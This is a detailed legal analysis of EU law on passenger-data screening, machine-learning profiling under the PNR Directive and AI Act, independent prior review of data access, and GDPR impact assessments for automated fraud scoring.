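The Court accepted that it is necessary to screen everyone who flies into or out of the EU, reusing its argument about circumvention from Opinion 1/15. A Member State may screen passengers on all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. Otherwise it must limit screening to particular routes, travel patterns or airports, and must have indications that justify the selection.

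A statistical argument that the judgment does not make supports the Court. When a system searches for something very rare, most of its hits will be wrong even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose that 100 of a million passengers are involved in serious crime, and that the software flags 90 of them and only 0.5% of everyone else. It will produce about 5,000 false hits, so 98% of the people it flags will be innocent. A high share of false positives therefore does not prove that the criteria were drawn up carelessly.

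If the check works, a passenger whose hit the unit discards will not be questioned at the airport, but an official will have read her booking closely. The Court mentioned this close reading when it assessed how serious the interference was. It set no maximum error rate, but it prohibited units from passing on a hit if the check reveals nothing that could give rise to a reasonable suspicion, or if they have reason to believe that the processing led to a discriminatory result.

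Critics think the system achieves too little for the number of people it affects. The EDPB made this objection in a letter of January 2021, well before the judgment. It took the 1.1 billion air passengers in the EU in 2018, subtracted domestic passengers and applied the Commission's 2019 rates to the remaining 924 million. This gave about 5.5 million hits a year, of which officials would discard some 4.4 million. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the units received data on practically all these flights, although some airlines were not yet connected, and because passenger totals count a frequent flyer once for every flight. Even if the true figure were only a quarter as large, officials would still discard more than a million hits a year.

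The EDPB contrasted these numbers with the Commission's evidence of success, mainly thirteen case studies with too little detail to be checked. In one, the screening led to the arrest of a fugitive with a six-year sentence for drug offences. The EDPB pointed out that border guards would have found him anyway when they checked his name in the SIS on arrival, so the passenger data had only given the police more time to prepare.

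That argument is strong for database matches, since a person on a wanted list can often be caught without screening the bookings of a whole aircraft. It is weaker for criteria, which can identify people who are on no list. In another of the Commission's cases, a passenger unknown to the police was arrested with 4 kg of heroin because his booking fitted criteria that a unit had created after arresting other smugglers. However, the Commission did not say how many travellers the same criteria had wrongly flagged. The Court had to rule on the Directive's validity with this evidence, and it was satisfied that the system had produced some results. It did not ask how many successes would justify several thousand false hits per million passengers.

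### Evidence before targeting

The judgment leaves some doubt about when a unit needs evidence. It requires reasonable suspicion before the unit passes on a hit, and Member States must check the link with air travel "in particular" during the manual review. A unit might conclude that it can screen broadly and resolve the legal questions after the software produces results.

The EDPB's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive*, adopted on 13 March 2025, rejects that approach. According to the statement, units should examine the objective link with air travel as early as possible, in particular before the screening begins. Facts and evidence must support the link, so a police officer's subjective expectation is not enough. The facts a unit uses to target travellers must themselves be capable of giving rise to a reasonable suspicion. The check during manual review is then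 an additional safeguard.

This probably means that the evidence must support the criterion. A unit that wants to flag a certain route and method of payment would need something like a file of past cases in which smugglers used them, as the unit in the heroin case apparently had. Taken literally, the wording could also mean that a unit needs grounds to suspect a passenger before its software may process her booking. That cannot be right for flights to and from the EU, because the Court allowed the units to screen all passengers on them without prior suspicion.

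Even on this reading, the EDPB asks for more than the Court did. The Court referred to people who "might" be reasonably suspected, a standard that is easier for a unit to meet than having to show in advance that its evidence could create reasonable suspicion. The EDPB's statement is not binding, but it is the common position of the national data protection authorities, which can inspect the units, so it indicates what they are likely to look for.

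The EDPB is less demanding about the link with air travel itself. It says an indirect link covers situations where processing passenger data from selected flights may help to prevent, detect or investigate a serious offence. If the usefulness of the data were enough, almost any serious offence could qualify. The statement's examples are narrower and match the Court's, covering people who use air travel to prepare an offence or evade prosecution.

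### What have Member States changed?

Some national laws fell short of the Directive even before the Court interpreted it. In 2020, the European Commission found that four Member States had not correctly transposed the ban on discriminatory criteria, and that four expressly allowed PNR data to be used for national security purposes beyond those in the Directive.

After the judgment, governments argued mainly about which flights within the EU they could still cover. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights* reports that several delegations saw significant disadvantages in screening only selected flights and wanted to explore "viable alternatives". According to Kuşkonmaz's *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (2023), French authorities suggested that units could collect the data from all flights but process only the data from selected flights. German authorities replied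 that collecting everything would already be the indiscriminate processing that the Court had prohibited. The German view fits the judgment better, since the Court treated the transfer of data to the unit as an interference in itself.

The Commission was more optimistic. According to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*, a Commission official told members of the European Parliament that the Member States were making significant progress, though at different rates. He added that Belgium would in principle be unable to keep its existing law.

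By March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the EDPB knew that some Member States had begun to adapt, but it still saw "a substantial lack of implementation efforts". It did not name the countries or give separate findings on databases and criteria. The EU legislature has acted on one point, by specifying how Member States must select flights within the EU in a 2025 regulation on advance passenger information (mainly passport and flight details). In *Strengthening detection of suspicious air travel patterns*, the Irish government announced proposed amendments to a 2026 bill. The amendments would bring Ireland's passenger data regime into line with the judgment and extend it to flights from other EU countries.

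When a Member State has not changed its law, its unit and its courts must still apply Article 6 as the Court interpreted it. A unit that searches an intelligence service's general files is therefore acting unlawfully, even if national law permits it. Improving the unit's practice is not enough, because the Court required the rules for choosing databases and criteria to be set out in national legislation, where passengers and judges can read them.

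## Can a self-learning system satisfy the rule on pre-set criteria?

A Passenger Information Unit could have an officer write screening rules after studying earlier arrests. It could also use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in records of past cases and turns them into a formula for scoring new passengers. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the PNR Directive rules out at least some machine-learning systems of this kind, but lawyers disagree about how many.

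### What changes when software learns the criteria

Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023) describes training as repeated feedback. Programmers give the software data about people whose history they know. They tell it whether it has correctly flagged someone with a terrorism conviction or flagged someone wrongly, and it adjusts its formula each time. Once the predictions are accurate enough, the programmers validate the model and the authority can use it.

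The formula consists largely of weights. Suppose a model gives 4 points for a certain route, 3 for paying cash and 2 for booking late, and flags anyone with at least 7 points. A passenger on that route who books early and pays cash scores 7 and is a hit. Another on the same route who books late and pays by card scores 6 and is not. If further training swaps the points for cash and late booking, the second passenger becomes a hit and the first does not, although the model still uses the same three facts and the same threshold. Real models can have thousands of weights, and the effects of those weights often do not simply add up.

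The software looks for correlations, so it may find a combination of facts that no officer would have thought relevant. This makes the method attractive, but it also means that nobody may know why the combination matters or whether it is a proxy for ethnic origin.

The legal position depends heavily on what happens to the model after training. A unit can freeze the model, so that the same formula scores every passenger until someone replaces it. A frozen model becomes outdated because smugglers change their habits after the training data were collected. To keep it current, the unit can retrain it every few months and have officials approve each new version before use, or let it update itself while it runs, with each new result changing the weights.

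Self-updating is the riskiest option, because the model's own results become its training data. Units often hear little about what happened to the people they report, so a model would probably have to learn from officials' decisions to confirm or discard its hits. If those officials confirmed hits on travellers from one region more readily than others, the model would give more weight to routes from that region and produce more such hits for them to confirm. The Verfassungsblog article warns that a model that keeps learning from biased data can reinforce existing discrimination in this way.

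### The Court's two reasons

In paragraph 194, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that "pre-determined" in the Directive excludes self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". It specifically mentioned the criteria and their weighting, so swapping the points in the example would count as a modification. Because the Court wrote "capable", a unit cannot defend a self-updating model by showing that its weights have hardly changed so far.

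The requirement probably applies to some systems that few engineers would describe as learning. Suppose a unit freezes its model but lets the software adjust the threshold every night so that it always flags 0.5% of passengers. The model's weights stay the same, but whether a traveller becomes a hit now depends on who else is flying. That assessment is hard to call pre-determined, since nobody chose the threshold applied to her.

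The Court's second reason, in paragraph 195, is that the opacity of artificial intelligence might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a hit. An official who cannot find out why the software flagged a passenger has little to examine, so the individual re-examination and the monitoring of lawfulness could become "redundant", by which the Court presumably meant pointless rather than unnecessary. The passenger may also lose her effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, because she cannot show that the hit was discriminatory.

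These consequences were serious because the scheme's legality depends on such checks. The Court required the officials who examine hits to verify that the criteria are non-discriminatory. It also required that a judge reviewing a decision be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them.

The Court referred to point 228 of Advocate General Pitruzzella's Opinion for both reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-817/19 Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a press release, summarises his view that the screening cannot use machine-learning systems, "which do not make it possible to ascertain the reasons" for a hit. That summary mentions only opacity, whereas the judges began with the word "pre-determined" and added opacity afterwards. It also leaves unclear whether all machine learning is excluded as opaque or only the opaque kind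 is. A commentary published on Verfassungsblog (2022) the next day interpreted his view as excluding "at least some" such systems.

### A ban on machine learning?

Kuşkonmaz reads the judgment as a "de facto ban" on machine learning, to the extent that the systems do not guarantee the right to an effective remedy. She doubts that authorities can meet that condition. Even if programmers choose in advance which facts a model may consider, training still determines how the model uses them, so the resulting rules are not necessarily pre-determined. Engineers can make a model more interpretable with diagrams or equations, but these may not give a passenger or a judge the reasons the law requires.

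Two of her arguments depend on how the systems work in practice. She assumes that passenger data are generally too varied for an interpretable model to detect unknown patterns in them, and that a screening system constantly takes in new data and updates its rules. The second assumption does not hold for a frozen model. There is also little public evidence about what the units use, and *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* found little technical information on national systems. In the Netherlands, for example, published documents name the portal that stores and analyses passenger data but do not specify its role in generating the criteria.

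*A Directive altered beyond recognition* argues that the Court prohibited algorithms that can change their criteria without human intervention or review "and/or" are too opaque for an effective remedy, rather than self-learning algorithms as such. The article accepts that this prohibition may cover most of the AI software available in 2022, but adds that later software might give satisfactory reasons for its results and that some training methods combine machine learning with human decisions. It regards this as a loophole that security agencies could exploit "if they just use the right AI systems". Kuşkonmaz shares the worry but replies that the right system would be hard to find, and that someone would have to examine each system separately.

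Even Patrick Breyer, who celebrated the ruling and was then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, described a limited ban. He welcomed the end of "non-transparent black-box" systems, a description that does not cover transparent ones.

The wording of the judgment supports both a broad reading, which excludes all machine learning, and a narrower one, which excludes only systems that rewrite their own rules without human intervention or review. The Court put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if the two terms meant the same, and it described opacity as a feature of AI technology in general. A reader could conclude that it thought all machine learning rewrites its own rules and meant to exclude all of it. But the Court had no need to mention human intervention or review if it wanted to ban the technique altogether. The word "pre-determined" also favours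 the narrower reading, since a frozen model is settled before it scores anyone. And the Court wrote that understanding a hit "might" be impossible and that passengers "may" lose their remedy, which is cautious language for an absolute prohibition.

A complete ban would also have odd results. Software trained on past cases can produce a rule of three yes-or-no questions that an official can apply by hand. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* reports that authorities increasingly base border profiles on patterns found through data mining. If an officer reads such a pattern, compares it with the case files and adopts it, the rule seems no less pre-determined than one the officer thought of alone.

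The narrower reading is therefore the better one, but it helps authorities less than talk of a loophole suggests. The argument in paragraph 194 stands on its own, because criteria that keep changing are not pre-determined, even if every change can be explained. The Court introduced opacity as a further point, with the words "It is important to add". This suggests that "and/or" means "or", and that either defect is enough to exclude a system.

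| Type of model | De facto ban | Limit on self-changing or opaque systems |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after training | Excluded, unless the unit can explain the learned rules well enough for an effective remedy | Lawful if officials, passengers and courts can understand why a hit arose |
| Retrained and re-approved at intervals | Excluded, with the same exception for each version | Lawful if people understand and approve each version before use, and its hits can be explained |
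| Updates itself in use | Excluded | Excluded, even if the software can explain each hit |

In practice, the two readings differ mainly over simple, well-documented models that stay fixed between approvals. Both exclude a large neural network, even a fixed one, if nobody can explain why it flagged a particular traveller.

### What human review must achieve

If human approval can make a retrained model lawful, the approval must be more than a formality. Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023) calls the exact scope of the prohibition debatable but says the Court clearly insists on meaningful human intervention. An official who signs off a list of 10,000 changed weights hardly meets that standard. The official could intervene more meaningfully by running the old and new versions on the same month of past bookings, examining the passengers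 whom only one version flags, and rejecting the new version if the difference has no good explanation.

A person must also approve any change to the criteria before the system applies it. Taken alone, the phrase "human intervention or review" might allow a model to update itself daily if an official audits the changes at the end of the month. But by then the unit would have screened thousands of people against criteria that nobody had approved. No person determined those criteria in advance, so a later audit does not cure the defect.

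The preference for human judgment has a drawback, since officers have biases too. The Verfassungsblog article on machine learning points out that officers' profiles may produce just as many false positives and be no more transparent. It suggests that the Court should have required safeguards against discrimination in the training itself and mechanisms for detecting discriminatory results. Officers' biases are a good reason not to assume that a handwritten rule is fairer, but a judge can at least read such a rule, whatever prejudice led the officer to write it. That may not be possible with a complex model.

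A later judgment suggests that some complex models may be able to meet the standard for explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that handing over a complex formula does not explain such a decision, but that showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. A unit could do this for a frozen model by changing one booking detail at a time. However, the case concerned the GDPR. A court reviewing a passenger's case must also be able to examine how the program operates, so such comparisons alone would probably not be enough.

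### Continued learning under the AI Act

The AI Act is more permissive. It defines an AI system as one that "may" adapt after deployment, and the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm that adapting is optional. The Act can therefore cover both frozen and self-updating models. A learned model for screening passengers would very likely count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes profiling by law enforcement authorities to detect or investigate crime.

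Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes "pre-determined by the provider" at the initial assessment and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. Article 15 also requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased results feed back into later ones.

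A provider could, for example, document that its model will adjust its weights every week using confirmed hits, within stated limits and with tests of its error rate. An update within that plan needs no new assessment. If the model starts using a data source outside the plan and this affects its compliance, the provider must have it assessed again. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations, so a unit that retrains a purchased model in an unforeseen way may have to do more than approve the new version internally.

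The AI Act and the PNR Directive both use the word "pre-determined", but they apply it to different things. The AI Act allows a provider to fix in advance how a model may change, while the PNR Directive requires the unit to fix the actual criteria in advance. As the example with cash and late bookings showed, someone who knows only that a weight will stay between 2 and 4 cannot tell whether a passenger will be flagged on a later date.

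### Do the two rules fit together?

In 2023, Kuşkonmaz warned that the judgment's limit on machine learning might contradict the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. The final text avoids a direct conflict. Under its recitals, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU legislation, and Article 2 leaves the Law Enforcement Directive unaffected. A provider may therefore market a model that keeps learning, while a Passenger Information Unit must switch off the learning function or hold back every update until a person has approved it. The unit can comply with both rules by following the stricter one. In practice, however, a unit may mistake a valid conformity assessment for proof that it is allowed to use every function of the product.

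Article 5 of the AI Act may also rule out some screening models altogether. It prohibits systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. A model that flags a previously unknown person from her booking alone fits that exemption poorly, because the human assessment begins only after the model flags her. Whether the prohibition applies then depends largely on whether the later human check means the prediction is no longer based "solely" on profiling, and on whether the model predicts future offences or looks for signs of a crime already under way.

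The Court's first reason has less force outside passenger screening, because it depends on a word in the PNR Directive that the general rules on police data do not contain. For instance, a police force that uses a self-updating model to search financial records does not break a rule on pre-determined criteria unless other legislation imposes one. The second reason applies more widely because the right to an effective remedy comes from the Charter. A police force acting within the scope of EU law would still have to explain to a court why its model singled someone out. If the model updates itself, the force would first have to reconstruct the version that was running at the time.

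## When must a court or independent body approve first?

A Passenger Information Unit whose databases and criteria meet every standard may still need outside approval before it acts. EU law sometimes requires a court or an independent administrative body to review a measure in advance, and in other situations allows the review to come after the measure has started. Routine screening of passengers who fly into or out of the EU does not need a judge's prior approval.

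### Border checks and later use of the same data

Opinion 1/15, on the draft passenger data agreement with Canada, treats the same booking record in two ways. In paragraph 197, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the use of passenger name record (PNR) data for security and border checks. It held that, because of the nature of these checks, this use cannot be limited to certain passengers, "nor can it be subject to prior authorisation". The Court reasoned that everyone who enters Canada must go through border control under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, and that screening bookings is part of that control.

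The Court did not explain further why prior authorisation is impossible, but a judge asked to authorise the screening of one traveller would have nothing to examine, since the border agency knows no more about her than about anyone else on the plane. The judge could only approve the screening of all passengers or of none, and the legislature has already made that choice.

Once Canada has admitted the traveller, officials have already checked her data, so they need "new circumstances" to use the data again during her stay. They also need objective evidence that the data might help to combat terrorism or serious transnational crime. The authority must submit a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative body and wait for its decision, except in cases of "validly established urgency". The same conditions apply to using her data after she leaves, if Canada has evidence that justifies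 keeping them.

The draft agreement did not meet these conditions. It contained an approval step, but that step took place entirely within the authority that wanted the data. Canada would have masked some parts of each record after 30 days and others after two years. To unmask them for an investigation, an official would have needed either special authorisation or permission from the head of the authority or a senior colleague.

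The Court applied the same conditions to disclosing records to other government authorities, because disclosure gives those authorities access to the data. Without those conditions, the border agency could have passed a record to a police force without any outside check.

### Automated analysis of everyone's communications

Three years later, in *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), the CJEU had to decide what kind of review a much larger form of screening requires. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, had challenged several surveillance laws. One of them, Article L. 851-3 of the French Internal Security Code, concerned traffic and location data, which show, for example, who contacted whom, when, and where their devices were.

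Under this law, the authorities set the parameters, and telecommunications companies checked all their users' data against them for signs of a terrorist threat. The analysis did not show the authorities whose data matched, but they could have the person identified later, so the CJEU treated the data as personal throughout. It called the interference "particularly serious" because the analysis covered people with not even a remote link to terrorism and was likely to reveal what kind of information they looked at online.

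The Court nevertheless allowed such analysis for a strictly limited period when a Member State faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The parameters must meet the standards that Opinion 1/15 set for criteria. Under paragraph 179, the decision authorising the analysis must be open to "effective review" by a court or an independent administrative body whose decision is binding. The reviewer must verify that the threat exists and that the authorities observe the conditions and safeguards.

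French law also allowed the authorities to collect traffic and location data about particular people in real time. The Court limited this to people whom the authorities have a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorist activities, and required a "prior review". In cases of justified urgency, the authorities may start collecting data before the review, but it must then take place within a short time.

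Review of automated analysis must be "effective", but that word does not determine when the review has to happen. If a court rules three weeks after companies start the analysis that there was no serious threat, it can stop the analysis, but the software will already have examined three weeks of data about the whole population. By contrast, a government that wants to follow one suspect's phone in real time normally cannot start until the reviewer has agreed.

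It seems backwards that the measure affecting everyone gets the later review. One explanation is that the two reviewers decide different questions. A court can examine whether the country faces a serious threat while the analysis is running, because the answer does not depend on facts about any individual. Whether there is a valid reason to suspect a particular person does depend on such facts, and once officials have seen where she goes and whom she calls, a later judgment cannot undo what they have learned.

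It also matters that officials do not yet see anyone's data when the companies run the analysis. If the software finds a match, a human must re-examine it before the authorities take a measure against the person, such as collecting their data in real time. The Court took a similar approach to orders requiring companies to preserve data they already hold and might otherwise delete. These orders must be subject to effective judicial review, but the judgment does not require that review to come first.

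This explains the Court's choice but only weakly justifies it. The Court held that automated analysis interferes with people's rights regardless of what happens to the data later, so a late review cannot undo that interference. But the requirement is only a minimum, so a Member State can require a court to approve the analysis before it starts, and the Court gave no reason against doing so.

### Two decisions about passenger data

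The CJEU required both types of review in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). It took the effective review of general measures from the 2020 judgment and the prior review of later use from Opinion 1/15.

| | Decision to screen all flights within the EU | Disclosure of a passenger's record after the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Everyone on those flights | One person, or a group with enough in common to form a "specific case" |
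| What the reviewer examines | Whether there is a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat, and whether the safeguards are observed | Whether the evidence supports the request |
| When the review takes place | Possibly after the decision | Before disclosure, or shortly afterwards in justified urgency |

If there is no such threat and a Member State screens only selected flights, it must reassess the selection regularly, but the Court did not expressly require a court or independent body to review it. In its 2025 statement, the EDPB leaves it to the Member State to ensure a review. It also accepts that a small country with few airports may end up selecting nearly all its flights within the EU, if the authorities have assessed each flight individually. Passengers could then face almost the same screening as during a terrorist threat, with less certainty that anyone outside the government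 will check the decision.

Suppose the passenger from Montreal lands in Brussels and the software does not flag her. Two months later, the police find her phone number in a suspected drug trafficker's notebook and want to see her booking. The number is a new circumstance, so they may request later disclosure, but the request may be refused. For serious crime, they need objective material capable of giving rise to a reasonable suspicion that she is involved in some way in an offence linked to air travel. A phone number alone may not be enough, since the suspect may also keep the numbers of people who have no part in any crime.

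The threshold is lower for terrorism, where the police need only objective material suggesting that the data could contribute effectively to combating a terrorist offence linked to air travel. They might therefore obtain the record of someone they do not suspect, such as a person who unknowingly shared a booking with a suspect.

In either case, the reviewer must examine the merits of the request "in full". *A Directive altered beyond recognition* says the independent body must establish the objective evidence for a suspicion. The Court's wording is less demanding, and has the reviewer check whether the evidence submitted is likely to substantiate the grounds for the request. The reviewer therefore does not have to investigate, but must be able to refuse if the police send only a name and a general reference to drug trafficking.

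The Court extended prior review to requests made in the first six months, before the unit masks the data that directly identify passengers. It reasoned that the legislature wanted the highest level of protection whenever investigators gain access to identifiable data, and requests can give them that access both before and after the six-month point.

The unit, by contrast, sends a confirmed hit to the police without a court's approval. The difference makes sense because pre-set criteria and lists of wanted people limit whom it can select before the flight, whereas investigators can ask about any passenger by name.

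### Who is independent enough to approve?

Prior review offers little protection if the reviewer wants the same result as the investigators. The CJEU set out its test of independence in *Prokuratuur* (March 2021), which concerned an Estonian law that let the public prosecutor's office authorise access to traffic and location data in criminal investigations.

Estonian law required prosecutors to act independently and to examine evidence for and against the suspect, which gave Estonia a reasonable case for trusting them. But the same office directed the investigation and represented the prosecution at trial. Prosecutors could also request data themselves, without any particular formalities, including data about people who were not suspects.

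The Court required a reviewer who can strike a fair balance between the needs of the investigation and the rights of the people whose data are at issue. The reviewer must be free from external influence and must be a third party to the authority requesting access. In criminal matters, the reviewer must also take no part in the investigation and be neutral towards the parties to the proceedings. A prosecutor who directs the investigation and may later bring the case to court fails this test, even if he is fair-minded.

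The Court also told the Estonian court that a judge's later review cannot make up for the missing approval, because the access would already have taken place. However, unlawful access does not always make the evidence unusable. Under the EU principle of effectiveness, a criminal court must disregard unlawfully accessed data if the accused cannot comment on them effectively, the judges have no knowledge of the field, and the data are likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. If the accused can comment effectively, the prosecution may therefore still be able to use data that a proper reviewer would have refused to release, unless national law is stricter.

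In *Ligue des droits humains*, the CJEU rejected Belgium's practice of letting the Passenger Information Unit approve requests for older passenger records. The PNR Directive allows approval by a judicial authority "or" by another competent national authority. The Court held that "or" makes the two equal alternatives, so the other authority must be about as independent and impartial as a court.

The Directive's history supported the same conclusion, because the legislature replaced a rule in the Commission's 2011 proposal that would have let the head of the unit permit access to the full data. Besides the unit's law enforcement role and seconded staff, the Court noted that the unit supplies its results to the police. A unit that approves a disclosure is therefore approving the release of its own work to authorities it works with closely.

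A Member State might try to solve the problem with a separate approvals desk within the unit or the police. The EDPB considers that this would in principle fall short, because the officer in charge, even if personally independent, would work within an authority that is not. It also expects the reviewer to have enough money and staff and to know enough about law enforcement. The Court did not mention these two conditions, but they are sensible. A reviewer with no staff and hundreds of requests a week would probably approve most of them, and one who knows nothing about police work could hardly tell a strong request from a weak one.

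According to the EDPB, the unit must still be satisfied that a request is duly reasoned and should set out in its internal procedures how it assesses this. It can therefore refuse a request that is not duly reasoned, but it cannot give final approval.

### Prior review on a large scale

In the cases so far, access to a particular person's data required prior review, but general measures did not. A French system for enforcing copyright did not fit this pattern, because each search led to a particular person but there were so many searches that a judge could hardly have reviewed them all.

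*A ‘necessary and limited development’ of the data retention case law* (Robinson, 2025) describes how the system works. Organisations representing copyright holders collect the IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, of people who share films or music illegally. They report these to a public authority, originally called Hadopi and now part of the media regulator Arcom. The authority asks the internet provider who the subscriber is and sends that person a warning, then another if there is a repeat infringement within a year. After a further infringement, it may refer the case to the public prosecutor. The subscriber then risks a fine of up to €3,000 for gross negligence or, for counterfeiting, three years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

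France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU after La Quadrature du Net and three other associations challenged the decree governing the system. The journal eucrim reported that the French court had pointed out that the volume of requests made prior review nearly impracticable. If, hypothetically, the authority identified one million subscribers a year, reviewers would face 4,000 requests on each of 250 working days. At ten minutes per request, the work would require about 90 full-time staff.

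According to a CJEU press release, the Advocate General thought that no prior review was necessary, for two reasons. The authority learns only who used an IP address to view one file at one moment, which is not enough to reconstruct what else the person did online. Its access is also strictly limited to what it needs for its task.

In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the CJEU agreed with him for most requests but not all. It accepted that the authority may identify subscribers without prior review if the law keeps the interference small. Internet providers must keep identities, IP addresses and other traffic data separate in a "genuinely watertight" way, so that nobody can combine them into a profile. Officials may use an IP address only to identify its holder with a view to possible measures. They may not track what else that person does online, and they may disclose which files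 the person consulted only to refer the case to the prosecutor.

When someone who has already infringed copyright more than once does so again, a court or an independent administrative body must review the case and give approval before the authority's officials link the subscriber's name with the titles of the works. By this stage the authority may hold several titles connected with the same subscriber. Although one film title usually reveals little about a person, a series of titles can reveal an interest in a political movement or a type of pornography. The authority does not need approval to ask the provider for the subscriber's name, without which it could not discover the earlier infringements.

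The Court's reasoning depends on whether the link allows "precise conclusions" about someone's private life. Robinson traces this idea through a decade of case law on communications data and suggests that the full Court, which hears only matters of exceptional importance, took the case partly to test it. The French case therefore adds a condition to the pattern in the earlier judgments. Prior review is necessary when an authority singles out particular people and its access to their data is likely to reveal a good deal about their lives.

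This condition is harder to apply than a count of infringements. The Court acknowledged that even an early match may be revealing in "atypical situations". La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) gives the example of works that allow conclusions about political opinions or sexual orientation. Software that counts infringements will not detect that a single title is sensitive, so someone would have to decide in advance which works need special treatment.

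The group's main complaint is that, in all other cases, the authority can access people's identities "on a massive and automated scale". *Hadopi law (2009–2026)* (2026), published by the European digital rights network EDRi, also concludes that the Court weakened its case law. The criticism is largely correct, because no independent body now reviews the authority's access to most subscribers' identities beforehand. Subscribers depend instead on technical separation at their internet provider, which they cannot inspect. The Court did require an independent body to examine the authority's own system at regular intervals.

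On 30 April 2026, exactly two years after the judgment, the Conseil d'État applied it and ordered the government to repeal core provisions of the decree, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Hadopi (2009–2026)* (2026). *The Council of State Overturns the « Graduated Response »* (Torregano, 2026) reports that the government must provide for separated storage and for independent oversight before any third match. The authority may still link names with the content of works to send the first and second warnings, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. France can therefore keep sending warnings on a large scale but needs an independent reviewer before the stage that can lead to prosecution.

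### Can the review itself be automated?

In the French case, the CJEU ruled that the review by a court or independent body "cannot be entirely automated" and must take place before the authority links the data. This follows from the test in *Prokuratuur*, which requires the reviewer to weigh the needs of the investigation against the person's privacy. A program can check that a subscriber received two earlier warnings, but this does not settle whether the case is serious enough to justify revealing what she watched.

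The word "entirely" allows software to help with the review. It could reject incomplete requests, gather the earlier warnings in one file or put the most sensitive cases first. It is less clear whether the software may also recommend a decision. If an official accepts 500 recommendations an hour, the review is not literally "entirely" automated, but she has only about seven seconds per case, which is too short to balance the interests involved.

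Proper human review should be feasible because the Court limited the requirement to repeated infringements and atypical cases. If 2% of the million requests in the earlier example needed review, the reviewing body would receive 80 a day. At ten minutes each, two people could read nearly all of them.

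## What must be assessed before a system goes into use?

EU law relies mainly on written assessments of the software by the organisations that build and use it, and an outside authority examines those assessments only in some cases. Prior review by a court or independent body usually concerns a particular request for data rather than the software itself.

Suppose a national benefits agency receives 200,000 claims a year and wants software that scores each one for fraud risk, so that its investigators can start with the highest scores. A company offers to train a model on the agency's past claims. The agency must first carry out a data protection impact assessment. The company, as provider, must then show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, and the agency, as deployer, must assess how its use of the system will affect fundamental rights. The data protection duties already apply,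 but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027.

### When does data protection law require an assessment?

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation must assess any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms before the processing starts. Such processing always includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The fraud scores qualify because an investigation can end with the agency stopping or reclaiming a benefit. The agency cannot avoid the assessment by leaving the final decision to an investigator, since Article 35 applies even when the decision is not solely automated.

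For less obvious cases, the national data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2017, which the EDPB later endorsed. The guidelines list nine criteria, and meeting two is usually enough to require a data protection impact assessment. The agency's system meets at least five: it scores people, uses data on a large scale, combines databases, affects vulnerable people and may prevent them from using a service.

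The agency has to finish the assessment before the company trains the model, because giving the company past claims for training is already a new use of claimants' data. An agency that waits until the software is ready has probably signed the contract by then, and will find it awkward to conclude that it needs a different system.

Public bodies have one exception. They need not repeat the assessment if a statute regulates the specific processing and the legislature assessed the impact when it adopted that statute, unless national law requires them to. This exception suits a fixed exchange of data between two registers better than a trained model, because a parliament can hardly assess a model that hasn't been built yet.

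### What must the assessment contain?

The agency must describe the planned processing and its purpose, and then assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. Here it would have to ask whether a simpler check, such as comparing declared income with tax records, would find about as much fraud with less data.

The agency must also assess the risks to claimants and plan measures to reduce them. Suppose tests suggest that the software will flag 10,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. If the agency suspends payment during each three-week investigation, 8,000 honest claimants a year will go three weeks without money they may need for rent. If it keeps paying until an investigator finds evidence of fraud, the software does much less harm. The company can supply information about the model, but it cannot write this assessment alone because the risks depend so much on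 the agency's procedures.

The agency must ask its data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, seek the views of claimants or their representatives. It must review the assessment when the risk changes, for instance if the agency begins to score another type of benefit. The GDPR does not require the agency to publish the assessment.

A late assessment can lead to a fine. In April 2022, the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's Tax Administration €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Of that sum, €450,000 was for waiting more than a year before asking the data protection officer for advice on the impact assessment. Not every Member State allows such fines, because the GDPR lets each one decide whether its authority may fine public bodies.

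### When must the data protection authority be consulted?

If the risk would remain high despite the agency's measures, Article 36 requires the agency to consult the data protection authority before it starts. If the authority thinks the plan would infringe the GDPR, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can take another six if the case is complex. The authority can suspend these periods while it waits for information.

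When consulted, the authority can warn the agency, order changes or prohibit the processing. The agency does not need the authority's approval to proceed, but the processing may still be unlawful even if the authority does not object. A Member State may also require prior authorisation for processing in the public interest, and the GDPR names social protection as an example. National law could therefore require the benefits agency to obtain permission first.

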